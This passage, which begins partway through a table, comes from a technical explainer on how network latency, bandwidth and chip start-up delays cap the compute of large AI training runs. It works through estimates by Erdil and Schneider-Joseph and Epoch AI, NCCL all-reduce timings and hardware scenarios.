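|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| 3 months | 2.3 × 10³¹ | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
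| 9 months | 2.1 × 10³² | 6 × 10³¹ | 7 × 10³⁰ |

For a given run length, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cap is the highest of the three. Epoch AI's within-node figure is higher only because it is for a run three times as long. Tripling the run length raises Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cap ninefold, because they hold depth constant, but raises Epoch AI's less than sixfold, because its larger model is also deeper. The across-node figures for two and three months are slightly too low, because a shorter run at the cap would need fewer chips and so have shorter delays.

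Short runs may be more realistic. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI cites recent reports that the training time of frontier models has stabilised at around two months, and it expects future growth in training compute to come mostly from more and better chips. In August 2024, it had expected runs to keep lengthening by about 20% a year, the trend among notable models, which would have made them about three times as long by 2030.

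The least favourable combination in the table, two-month runs with communication across nodes, gives a cap of 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, only about seven times the compute that Epoch AI projects for 2030. Growth of four to five times a year would close that gap in little more than a year. A developer who reached the cap could raise it about tenfold by training for nine months instead of two.

### More or fewer than 20 tokens per parameter

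Both sources assume the Chinchilla rule, but developers often depart from it. Falcon-180B stayed close to the rule, with about 19 training tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, however, used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That implies roughly 16 trillion tokens, or about 40 per parameter.

Growth rates in *AI in 2030* suggest that the number of training tokens per parameter has been rising. Epoch AI reports that language models' training datasets have grown 2.7 times a year and their training compute four to five times. Since training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, the number of parameters would have grown only 1.5 to 1.9 times a year, and the number of tokens per parameter 1.5 to 1.8 times. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and tokens would have grown at the same rate. This inference is rough because the two trends cover different sets of models. For mixture-of-experts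 models, the parameter estimate also includes only the parameters that each token uses. Epoch AI expects the growth of human-written data to slow, which could stop the number of tokens per parameter from rising.

If depth stays the same, the cap is proportional to the number of tokens per parameter. At 40 tokens per parameter, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cap would be about 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP instead of 2.3 × 10³¹.

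The penalty is smaller if depth follows the Hoffmann trend, because a smaller model is also shallower and each step takes less time. The cap is then inversely proportional to the 0.57 power of the ratio of tokens to parameters. At 40 tokens per parameter, Epoch AI's cap of 6 × 10³¹ would fall to about 4 × 10³¹. At 200, it would fall by a factor of about four, whereas Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cap would fall by a factor of ten.

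Undertraining raises the cap, but how much it helps depends on whether the developer is short of data or short of time. Epoch AI estimates that developers who run out of data could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 before the gain from extra compute fell to a tenth of what it would be under the Chinchilla rule. Under a latency limit, undertraining helps less because the larger model has more layers, which lengthen each training step. If depth followed the trend, undertraining by a factor of 3,000 would raise the cap about a hundredfold, but the run would process less than a fifth as many tokens. Epoch AI left undertraining out of its latency estimate because it found little to gain from it.

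### Mixture-of-experts models

The effect of sparsity on the cap depends on which parameters the Chinchilla rule should count. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula lowers the cap for sparse models because it includes every parameter, even those a given token doesn't use. If the rule applied only to the parameters each token uses, the cap would be the same as for a dense model, because the run could process the same number of tokens with the same arithmetic per token.

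Nobody had settled which version was right when they wrote. They suggest that researchers check whether the best amount of data for a sparse model grows in line with its total number of parameters. Epoch AI left sparsity out of its latency estimate because of the same uncertainty, and noted that sparsity might change how much data a model of a given depth should use.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point to a study of scaling in mixture-of-experts models that fixed the number of experts at 64. Under their formula, 64 experts would lower the cap on training compute from 2.3 × 10³¹ to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Restoring the original cap through larger batches would take 32 million tokens per step, the amount their batch-size rule allows.

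GPT-4 offers only a weak test of their batch-size rule, because neither its number of experts nor its batch size is an official figure. They assume it has eight experts, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule then gives a batch of about 24 million tokens, but people have speculated that OpenAI used 60 million. If that speculation is right, the rule underestimates the batch size by a factor of 2.5, and correcting it would raise the cap about sixfold.

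### Compute spent outside the training steps

All these estimates count only the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes. Developers can also use compute to generate synthetic data, and they can do much of this work before training starts or on other chips during training. That adds to the total compute without adding sequential steps.

Epoch AI considers a case in which a smaller model generates the training data for a model trained with ten times as much compute, and finds that generating the data would take about as much compute as training. A run at the wall could then use twice as much compute in total. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to generate games as to train the model.

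Training a model on its own attempts doesn't always avoid the latency limit, because an update may have to wait for a new round of attempts from the latest version. A language model writes each attempt one token at a time, and every token must pass through all the layers before the next can begin. When an update has to wait, this generation time makes the training step longer.

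## How does limited bandwidth slow training before latency stops it?

Limited bandwidth leaves chips waiting for data much of the time, long before a training run is large enough to reach the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in a three-month run on H100s, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once training compute exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute at the latency wall. This threshold is the efficient-scaling limit. Developers can go past it, but they then pay for chips that are partly idle. In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach the limit in about three years.

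### Why smaller pieces mean more waiting

A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second at 8-bit precision, where each number is one byte. (A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP.) Its memory can move 3.35 terabytes per second, so the GPU must do about 299 multiply-adds for every byte moved to stay busy.

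Multiplying two d × d matrices takes d³ multiply-adds, but the GPU moves only 3d² numbers, since it reads two matrices and writes one. At one byte per number, that gives d/3 multiply-adds per byte, which reaches 299 when d is about 896. At that size, the arithmetic and the data movement each take about 0.72 microseconds. The GPU can do both at once, so neither delays the other.

Suppose eight GPUs share this multiplication by cutting each of its three dimensions in half. Each GPU does an eighth of the arithmetic, which takes 0.09 microseconds, but moves a quarter of the data, which takes 0.18 microseconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle half the time, and the eight GPUs are only four times as fast as one, even before counting the time they spend exchanging results.

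An H100 can't stay busy multiplying matrices if any dimension is below 299, however large the others are. In training, the smallest dimension is usually the number of tokens that a GPU processes at once, because pipeline parallelism cuts the batch into many microbatches.

Network bandwidth also limits how finely GPUs can divide the weights. GPUs that share a weight matrix must add up their partial sums after each multiplication. Halving the sides of each GPU's square of weights cuts its arithmetic to a quarter but its partial sums only to half. Giving each GPU more tokens doesn't help, because that increases the arithmetic and the partial sums equally. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a node of eight H100s needs a square of about 26,400 by 26,400 weights for the network between nodes to keep up with the arithmetic.

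### Pipeline bubbles

Part of a pipeline sits idle while it fills with microbatches and while it empties. This idle time is called the pipeline bubble. On the simple schedule, a pipeline of 100 groups needs about 1,900 microbatches to bring the idle share down to 5%. A batch of 4 million tokens would then leave only about 2,100 tokens in each microbatch, and copies of the model would have to split those tokens further. The GPUs also have to read the weights again for every microbatch.

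Interleaving reduces the bubble by giving each group several separate blocks of layers, so each microbatch goes through the pipeline several times. Using two blocks per group shrinks the bubble as much as doubling the number of microbatches would, but roughly doubles the communication between groups.

*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) eliminates the bubble by splitting the backward pass in two. Each group first computes and sends the gradients that the group below needs, then computes those for its own weights when it would otherwise be idle. In their experiments, this gave up to 23% more throughput than a standard schedule with a similar memory limit. The version that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use needs at least 199 microbatches for 100 groups. It uses about twice as much memory as interleaving, but very large clusters have memory to spare.

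### A run at the efficient-scaling limit

These minimum sizes determine how many H100s can work efficiently on one run. Take a 100-layer model with a batch of 4 million tokens, and give each layer its own group of nodes:

1. The zero-bubble schedule needs about 200 microbatches, so each contains 20,000 tokens.
2. A node needs about 590 tokens at a time for its memory to keep up, so about 34 copies of the model can share each microbatch.
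3. At the limit, the model has about 13 trillion parameters. Cutting its weight matrices into squares of 26,400 by 26,400 gives about 90 pieces per matrix.

The run can therefore use 100 × 34 × 90, or about 300,000 nodes, which contain 2.4 million GPUs. In three months at full speed, they perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The run would cost about $19 billion at $3.50 per GPU-hour, the September 2024 rental price that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite.

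A bigger model has bigger matrices, so more nodes can share it. But the number of nodes grows only in proportion to the parameters, while the training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Past the limit, the developer has to split the matrices into smaller pieces or let the run take longer.

### The simulator

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph checked this kind of calculation with a simulator. For a given amount of training compute, the simulator works out the model's shape and batch size from assumed trends. It tries every way of dividing the work among a given number of GPUs, using all four kinds of parallelism within and between nodes, and picks the fastest. It then searches for the smallest cluster that can finish training within three months.

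The estimate for each multiplication accounts for arithmetic speed, bandwidth at several levels of the GPU's memory, and start-up delay. It also uses lower clock speeds to match those measured under heavy load, when chips slow down to avoid overheating.

Most of the simulator's omissions make its results optimistic. It assumes that GPUs never fail and always run at a constant speed. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention and mostly ignores how switches connect the nodes. One of its example networks has a latency of 5 microseconds between nodes, whereas *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports latencies of up to tens of microseconds on a large cluster.

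The table compares its limits with those from the formula behind the worked example. The second column shows the shortest time a multiplication can take without bandwidth leaving the arithmetic units idle. This time follows from the minimum sizes in the formula.

| GPU | Shortest efficient multiplication (microseconds) | Formula, dense models (FLOP) | Simulator, dense models (FLOP) | Simulator, mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
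|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | about 400 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 (2020) | about 90 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 (2022) | about 104 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The H100's limit is lower than the A100's because its arithmetic speed improved more than its bandwidth. A node of H100s does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as a node of A100s, but has only 2 times the network bandwidth and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. The smallest efficient piece therefore contains 3.7 times as much arithmetic, so it takes longer to finish despite the faster chip. The H100's utilisation starts to fall at a slightly smaller scale as a result, but it is still the better chip for almost any run, since a developer would need about three times as many A100s to do the same work.

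The best way to divide the work depends on the bottleneck. In the simulations, tensor parallelism did well when memory bandwidth was scarce, because it can split the weights along two dimensions. When latency was the bottleneck, data parallelism did better, because it incurs the network delay only twice per batch.

### When more chips help and when they do not

Past the efficient-scaling limit, extra chips still speed up a run, but each one contributes less. When N GPUs split a multiplication evenly along all three dimensions, each GPU's arithmetic falls by a factor of N, but the data it must transfer falls by only N^(2/3). Bandwidth is the limit here, so the time also falls by N^(2/3), and utilisation falls by a factor of N^(1/3). Pipeline parallelism adds a fourth dimension to split along, which reduces the loss of utilisation to a factor of N^(1/4). On these estimates, finishing a run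 ten times as fast takes 22 to 32 times as many chips, and so two to three times as many chip-hours.

That trade ends when multiplications reach the 9-microsecond latency floor.

The gap between the efficient-scaling limit and the wall has two parts, the first due to bandwidth and the second to latency. If bandwidth were unlimited, the H100s could shorten each multiplication from 104 microseconds to 9, and about 12 times as many steps would fit into the run. Because compute grows with the square of the number of steps, the limit would rise about 130-fold, to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Beyond that point, latency alone would reduce utilisation.

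The remaining factor of nine comes from the pipeline schedule, because a step that keeps every group busy takes three times as long as the shortest possible step. A developer who cares only about speed can give up the efficient schedule and reach the latency wall, at 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. But each group then performs six multiplications in a step long enough for 400, so it is idle at least 98% of the time.

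Cost would probably stop a developer before latency did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Measurements on large clusters

No published run is large enough to test the efficient-scaling limit directly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a test at Meta on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. Each GPU sustained about 450 trillion FLOP per second, about 45% of its peak at 16-bit precision or 23% at 8-bit. If the whole cluster ran at that speed for three uninterrupted months, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 60 times below the limit.

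Low utilisation at this scale is consistent with the simulator, because the limit is relative to what a single chip can sustain, not to its theoretical peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives 21% of 16-bit peak for steady pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs. It's hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from communication without a single-chip measurement of the same model.

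Tests that vary the number of GPUs are more informative. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at Nvidia. When they tripled both the number of GPUs, from 4,096 to 12,288, and the batch size, throughput per GPU fell by only 2%. This is the easy case, because each GPU's share of the work stays the same. When they doubled the GPUs from 6,144 to 12,288 and kept the batch constant, total throughput rose 1.83 times. The cube-root and fourth-root estimates imply a rise of only 1.6 to 1.7 times, so bandwidth was not yet the main limit. But the batch contained about 100 million tokens, 25 times as many as in the worked example.

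Small models lose much more efficiency as GPUs are added. In *SCAPE* (2026), going from 4 to 64 GPUs made training only 5 times as fast for a 500-million-parameter model and 2.8 times as fast for a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Both results are worse than the cube-root estimate, probably because the GPUs split only the batch, so each one had to exchange gradients for the whole model regardless of how many GPUs there were. Sending much less data raised the smaller model's scaling efficiency on 64 GPUs from 31% to as much as 64%, which suggests that bandwidth was the bottleneck.

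Other simulators also predict efficiency losses at scales well below the efficient-scaling limit. *MoFa* (2025) predicted that Llama 3 405B would scale at only 83% of linear on clusters of 64 to 8,192 GPUs, even with a large batch. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared a simulator's predictions with measured utilisation, but only on clusters of up to 512 GPUs.

The simulator's most doubtful assumption may be that GPUs can keep computing during most communication, except for data-parallel communication, which it treats as a separate phase. Meta's engineers report nearly the opposite in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025). They say data-parallel communication usually overlaps well with other work, while tensor-parallel communication often stops arithmetic completely. Fan and colleagues explain that this happens because a GPU cannot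 add up partial sums until it has computed them. If communication takes as long as arithmetic and the two can't overlap, utilisation is 50%, whereas the formula assumes it is full.

For one pipeline group of 1,024 GPUs training Llama 405B, *MCCL* (2026) attributes about 34% of training time to tensor-parallel communication and less than 1% to data-parallel communication. Each tensor-parallel message is 256 megabytes. Even at 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of the fast links in Nvidia's test, each would take about 0.28 milliseconds to send, roughly 30 times the latency floor, so bandwidth still slows these exchanges more than latency does.

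One slow connection can also slow down a whole cluster. In *TRANSIT* (2026), cutting the network bandwidth of one of the 16 nodes to a quarter halved the training speed of all 64 GPUs. The simulator doesn't capture this because it assumes constant speeds.

Failures may waste more training time than limited bandwidth does at today's largest scales. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. With a conventional restart, which takes about 10 minutes, only 44% of the time is spent training. Their system lets the other copies of the model continue while one recovers, which they estimate would raise the share to 80%.

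Epoch AI treats failures as an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call them "likely manageable". But if failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, there would be a failure about every 45 seconds among the 2.4 million H100s in the worked example. Even the improved system stalls for about three minutes per failure, though its developers expect to halve that. A run at the efficient-scaling limit would therefore need much faster recovery or much more reliable hardware before bandwidth became its main problem.

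## What sets the shortest time for one transformer layer?

The shortest time for one transformer layer depends on how many matrix multiplications must run one after another and on the delay that comes with each. A chip takes a few microseconds to start a multiplication, and chips that split a multiplication between them take a few more to add up their partial sums. The total delay per multiplication is currently roughly 6 to 20 microseconds when the chips are in the same node and about 60 when they are spread over 16 nodes.

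### Starting a multiplication

A GPU can't do any arithmetic until a program called a kernel has started on it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured how long this takes on an A100 by timing multiplications of many sizes with cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix arithmetic. For large matrices, the time grew with the cube of the matrix size, as the amount of arithmetic does. For smaller ones it grew only linearly, probably because there was too little work to occupy all of the chip's processors. Below a certain size, the time stayed at about 4.5 microseconds.

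An A100 can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit multiply-adds per second. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million multiply-adds, or 6.4 nanoseconds of arithmetic, but the operation lasts 4.5 microseconds, about 700 times as long. At full speed, the chip could multiply two 890 × 890 matrices in the same time. Splitting a multiplication into pieces much smaller than this size therefore saves almost no time.

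The GPU spends part of the 4.5 microseconds setting up the kernel and clearing it away, and part on memory access. Data moves from main memory to a cache shared by the whole chip, then to a smaller memory beside each processor, then to the registers that feed the arithmetic units, and the results return the same way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do not separate the two parts, but memory access is probably the smaller one. They describe 900 nanoseconds as only several times the latency of a typical memory access, which suggests a few hundred nanoseconds per access.

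Chips can also fetch weights early, while they wait for the network. Erdil (2025) notes in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a study of the cost and speed of running trained models, that 35 GPUs with 50 megabytes of cache each could together hold an entire layer of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B.

The 4.5-microsecond start-up delay depends on off-the-shelf software as well as the chip, so a custom kernel might start faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this would not change their conclusion much, because the network adds a similar delay. Removing the start-up delay entirely would halve their 9-microsecond minimum and raise the latency wall fourfold, a change smaller than the uncertainty in their estimate.

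### Sending a message to another chip

Within a node, GPUs send messages over NVLink. The file *comm_analysis.py* in PyTorch, a widely used software package for training, lists a latency of 0.6 microseconds for each NVLink hop and 1 microsecond for a hop over PCI, the ordinary connection between a computer's components. Both numbers come from Nvidia's NCCL library.

A message between nodes takes on the order of 1 microsecond over InfiniBand, a low-latency type of network, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Ethernet can be slower. Epoch AI cites about half a microsecond for a modern Ethernet switch to forward a packet, and assumes that signals travel through 200 metres of optical fibre per microsecond. A message that passes through three such switches and 100 metres of fibre would therefore take about 2 microseconds, not counting time spent in software at either end.

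That software can take longer than the journey. The receiving GPU has to detect when its data has arrived, and *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes three protocols for this: Simple, LL (low latency) and LL128. Simple uses nearly all the bandwidth, but its synchronisation brings the delay to about 6 microseconds per hop. LL attaches a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, so the receiver can use each piece as soon as it arrives. This cuts the delay to about 1 microsecond per hop but leaves only 25% to 50% of the bandwidth for data. LL128 sends 120 bytes of data with each 8-byte flag. It takes about 2 microseconds per hop and uses about 95% of the bandwidth.

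The lowest latency therefore requires accepting lower bandwidth, which matters unless messages are very small. In Erdil's example, eight H100s each process 100 tokens, with 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. At the 112 gigabytes per second that LL allows, moving the data adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce, more than the latency itself.

### An all-reduce among eight GPUs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of a node, a figure from a 2018 Nvidia presentation. Counting hops gives a similar time. In a ring of R GPUs, completing the sums takes R − 1 hops, and passing the totals around takes another R − 1. Eight GPUs therefore need 14 hops, or about 14 microseconds at the 1 microsecond per hop that Erdil uses.

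Epoch AI's figure of 9.2 microseconds covers only three of the eight GPUs. When developers split a weight matrix along both rows and columns, each GPU exchanges partial sums only with the other GPUs in its row or column.

A user on Nvidia's developer forum reported a much faster recent test in *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper*. An all-reduce among eight H200 or H800 GPUs, both close relatives of the H100, took about 2.3 microseconds. This is a single unverified result for a message of only 8 bytes. The user had also tuned the system for the test, and the same tuning might not suit a training run. Nvidia's *Understanding NCCL Tuning to Accelerate GPU-to-GPU Communication* recommends overriding NCCL's own choices only when benchmarking.

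Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 4.5 microseconds for the network, about twice the tuned result. If that result holds up, their allowance is realistic within a node and optimistic only for communication between nodes.

Near the latency wall, chips incur the start-up delay and the network delay one after the other. In today's training runs, engineers can overlap some of the network delay with computation by cutting an all-reduce into pieces and starting the next computation on the first piece while the others are in transit. Erdil points out that simple ways of doing this seem to incur the latency once per piece. The added latency is tolerable when each multiplication takes a millisecond, but not when it takes 9 microseconds.

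### The NCCL formula

For larger groups of GPUs, Erdil derived an approximate all-reduce latency from the same NCCL constants that Epoch AI used:

t = 6.8 + 1.2 × (g − 1) + 10 × log₂ s microseconds,

where g is the number of participating GPUs in each node and s is the number of nodes.

- The 6.8 is the cost of launching the operation. It applies to every all-reduce, however few GPUs take part.
- The 1.2 is the cost of each additional GPU in a node. It consists of two NVLink hops of 0.6 microseconds, one to collect the partial sums and one to return the totals.
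- The 10 is the cost of each doubling in the number of nodes, which adds a level to the tree at 5 microseconds each way.

With all eight GPUs of one node, the formula gives 6.8 + 8.4 = 15.2 microseconds. For all 128 GPUs in 16 nodes, the calculation is:

1. Launching the operation takes 6.8 microseconds.
2. Seven additional GPUs per node take 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 microseconds.
3. Sixteen nodes form a tree with four levels, which take 4 × 10 = 40 microseconds.
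4. The all-reduce therefore takes 55.2 microseconds. With 4.5 microseconds to start the multiplication, the total is 59.7.

Communication between nodes accounts for almost three quarters of the all-reduce time. Using fewer GPUs per node hardly helps, because the all-reduce would still take 46.8 microseconds with one GPU in each of the 16 nodes.

The tree is still much faster than a ring. A ring through all 128 GPUs would need 254 hops, which would take at least 150 microseconds even if every hop were as fast as NVLink. With a tree, going from 16 nodes to 1,024 adds only 60 microseconds.

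These constants are estimates built into the software, not measurements of a particular cluster, and they could be too high or too low. The 2.3-microsecond test result is shorter than the formula's launch time alone, but Epoch AI suspects that all-reduces of intermediate-sized messages take longer than the constants imply. Epoch AI also reports Meta's claim that its own version of NCCL, built for high-latency networks, can save tens of microseconds. If that is right, software caused a large part of the delay on Meta's clusters.

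Ordinary profiling tools record only the start and end of each call, so they can't show how long the steps within it take. *Enhancing the Performance Analysis of NCCL GPU Collectives* (Cerar, 2026) describes a tracer built into NCCL that times the individual send, receive and reduce steps. The experiments covered messages from 4 kilobytes to 1 gigabyte, so the smallest was 500 times the size of the one in the forum test. Compiler developers are also uncertain about communication time. OpenXLA's *LHS Cost Model* describes how the XLA compiler estimates it from the type of operation, the amount of data and the number of nodes. Users can adjust the system properties the compiler uses in the estimate.

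### Two multiplications per layer or four?

The delay for one multiplication has to be multiplied by the number that run in sequence. In a standard transformer layer, six steps depend on one another:

1. The chips multiply each token's list of numbers by weights to produce three new lists, called queries, keys and values. They can produce all three at the same time.
2. They multiply queries by keys to score how relevant each token is to each other token.
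3. They use the scores to form a weighted sum of the values.
4. They multiply the result by another weight matrix, the post-attention projection.
5. The feed-forward block multiplies the result by a matrix that lengthens the list.
6. A second matrix shortens it again.

Erdil counts four multiplications, steps 1, 4, 5 and 6. He leaves out steps 2 and 3 because they need little arithmetic when the text is short. Epoch AI also counts four, but includes the attention computation in place of step 4. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two, steps 5 and 6, with steps 1 and 4 running alongside them.

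Leaving out steps 2 and 3 is reasonable when counting arithmetic but less so when estimating latency, because a kernel takes about 4 microseconds to start no matter how little work it does. Developers can combine the two steps in one kernel, but a standard layer still needs five launches in a row. Some newer feed-forward blocks have an extra weight matrix, but it does not lengthen the sequence because chips can apply it at the same time as the matrix in step 5.

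A layer can need fewer all-reduces than matrix multiplications. If developers split the weights along only one dimension, each chip can pass its own output from the first matrix of a pair directly to the second, so only the second needs an all-reduce. This table shows the number of all-reduces in the forward pass through one layer.

| Layer design | Weights split along one dimension | Weights split along both |
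|---|---|---|
| Attention, then feed-forward block | 2 | 4 |
| Attention and feed-forward block in parallel | 1 | 2 |

Falcon-180B corresponds to the lower left cell. Splitting along one dimension suits small groups of chips, because with many chips it moves more data than splitting along both. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, though, splitting along one dimension often did better when latency was the bottleneck, because it has half as many network delays.

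The next table shows how the delay and the number of multiplications affect the latency wall. It uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures of 4 million tokens per batch, 100 layers and a three-month run. The layer times cover both the forward and backward passes.

| Basis for the delay | Delay per multiplication (microseconds) | Layer time, two multiplications per pass (microseconds) | Cap with two (FLOP) | Cap with four (FLOP) |
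|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned test within a node | 6.3 | 25 | 4.7 × 10³¹ | 1.2 × 10³¹ |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's floor | 9 | 36 | 2.3 × 10³¹ | 5.8 × 10³⁰ |
| NCCL formula, one full node | 19.7 | 79 | 4.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| NCCL formula, 16 full nodes | 59.7 | 239 | 5.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

The first row adds the 2.3-microsecond all-reduce and Erdil's figure of 4 microseconds for launching a kernel on an H100. This is the most favourable case, and it assumes that every all-reduce stays inside a node, which is unrealistic for a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

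The lowest cap in the table, 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is close to what Epoch AI expects the largest runs to use by 2030. It is probably too low, because it combines the slowest network with a batch of only 4 million tokens. Epoch AI's across-node cap for a run of the same length is about nine times as high, mainly because Epoch AI assumes more batch tokens per layer. Even so, the choice of network changes the cap more than anything else in the table. Going from one node to 16 lowers the cap about ninefold, while going from two multiplications to four lowers it fourfold.

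### Evidence from models that generate text

These delays are already a practical problem when trained models generate text, because each token needs its own forward pass. Providers' serving speeds therefore indirectly measure the time per layer.

Erdil starts with a simple model of this process. It assumes that N GPUs share each multiplication and that √N of them take part in each all-reduce:

time per token = layers × all-reduces per layer × 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds + (time for one GPU to read all the weights) / N.

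Adding GPUs increases the network latency and reduces the time spent reading weights, so beyond a certain number of GPUs the model runs more slowly. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights at 16-bit precision, which one H100 would need about 42 milliseconds to read. With four all-reduces per layer, the best number of GPUs is 26. Each token then takes about 4.3 milliseconds, so the model generates about 234 tokens per second. Network latency takes up about 2.6 milliseconds per token, or roughly 60% of the time.

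This simple version omits the fixed time needed to launch each kernel and all-reduce, and providers' real speeds suggest that this time matters. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second and Llama 3 8B at about 400, against a predicted maximum of 966 for the 8B model. Adding 4 microseconds for each kernel and 6.8 for each all-reduce would lower the predictions to about 130 for the 70B model and 410 for the 8B model.

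The close match is suggestive but not conclusive. Providers may choose slower setups because they are cheaper. They may also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Erdil estimates that this can roughly halve the time per token for Llama 3 70B, so each pass may take longer than the time per token.

Erdil cites similar data for Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The tests ran PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022, on clusters of TPU v4 chips. The best times per token were 4 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter version, 13 for the 62-billion version and 32 for the 540-billion version. The largest version has 118 layers, so each layer took about 270 microseconds. PaLM computes attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, which leaves two multiplications per layer, at about 135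 microseconds each.

That is an upper limit on the TPU's delays, because it also includes the time for arithmetic and for reading weights from memory. It doesn't show how long a TPU takes to start a multiplication or send a message. But the pattern across the three models supports Erdil's account of latency, which predicts that the shortest time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The largest PaLM has about 67 times as many parameters as the smallest and took eight times as long, and the square root of 67 is about 8.2.

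### Faster chips, similar delays

Arithmetic has become much faster since 2017, while the time to start a multiplication has hardly changed. The table shows how much arithmetic each GPU could do at 16-bit precision during that start-up time.

| GPU | Multiply-adds per second | Shortest multiplication (microseconds) | Multiply-adds possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 6.3 × 10¹³ | about 4.5 | 280 million |
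| A100 (2020) | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 | 700 million |
| H100 (2022) | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 | 2 billion |

Only the A100's start-up delay is a published measurement. The V100 figure is based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's description of other GPUs as similar, and the H100 figure is the approximate value Erdil uses in his calculations. Between the V100 and the H100, arithmetic speed and the network bandwidth of a node both rose about eightfold, and memory bandwidth rose 3.7 times. The start-up delay fell by at most about a tenth, so the amount of arithmetic a GPU could have done during each delay rose about sevenfold.

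The trend in all-reduce latency is harder to judge. The drop from 10 microseconds in 2018 to 2.3 microseconds in the recent forum test may reflect differences in message size and tuning as much as differences in hardware. In the same forum post, an 8-byte all-reduce took about 3 microseconds on eight B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, some 30% longer than on the older Hopper chips under the same conditions. The B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic per second as the H100.

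Few other public measurements of Blackwell exist. In March 2026, Chen and Patel wrote in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* that nobody had yet published a study timing the data-centre chip's low-level instructions with a focus on AI workloads.

A new generation of chips therefore raises the maximum speed by less than its faster arithmetic suggests. In Erdil's full model, the maximum for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights is 105 tokens per second on V100s, 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s. That is a 45% gain over two generations, while arithmetic speed rose eightfold. The number of GPUs needed to reach the maximum fell from 102 to 24. Similarly, faster chips reduce the number that a developer would need to reach the latency wall, but they raise the wall only if their delays also shrink.

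## How far could new hardware lower the floor?

New hardware could probably raise the latency wall about a hundredfold at most. That would take a tenfold cut in every delay, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard as close to the limit of anything like present technology. Some chips sold for fast inference (running trained models) already seem to achieve part of that cut, but only for models small enough to fit on a few chips.

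### Five hardware scenarios

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated five versions of an H100 cluster. In some, every delay inside the GPU and on the network is a tenth of its present length. In others, a hypothetical network connects any number of GPUs at the speed of the NVLink connections inside a node. The table shows the efficient-scaling limit for each version.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
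|---|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 cluster | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speeds across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these changes | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Latencies cut tenfold and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, shorter delays alone raise the limit 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. On an ordinary cluster, a multiplication has to last about 104 microseconds or the GPUs wait for data, so cutting a 9-microsecond delay saves little. If every link ran at NVLink speed, the GPUs could work efficiently on much smaller pieces, but the 9-microsecond delay would then take up most of the time. After both changes, unlimited bandwidth would less than double the limit, because latency is again the main constraint.

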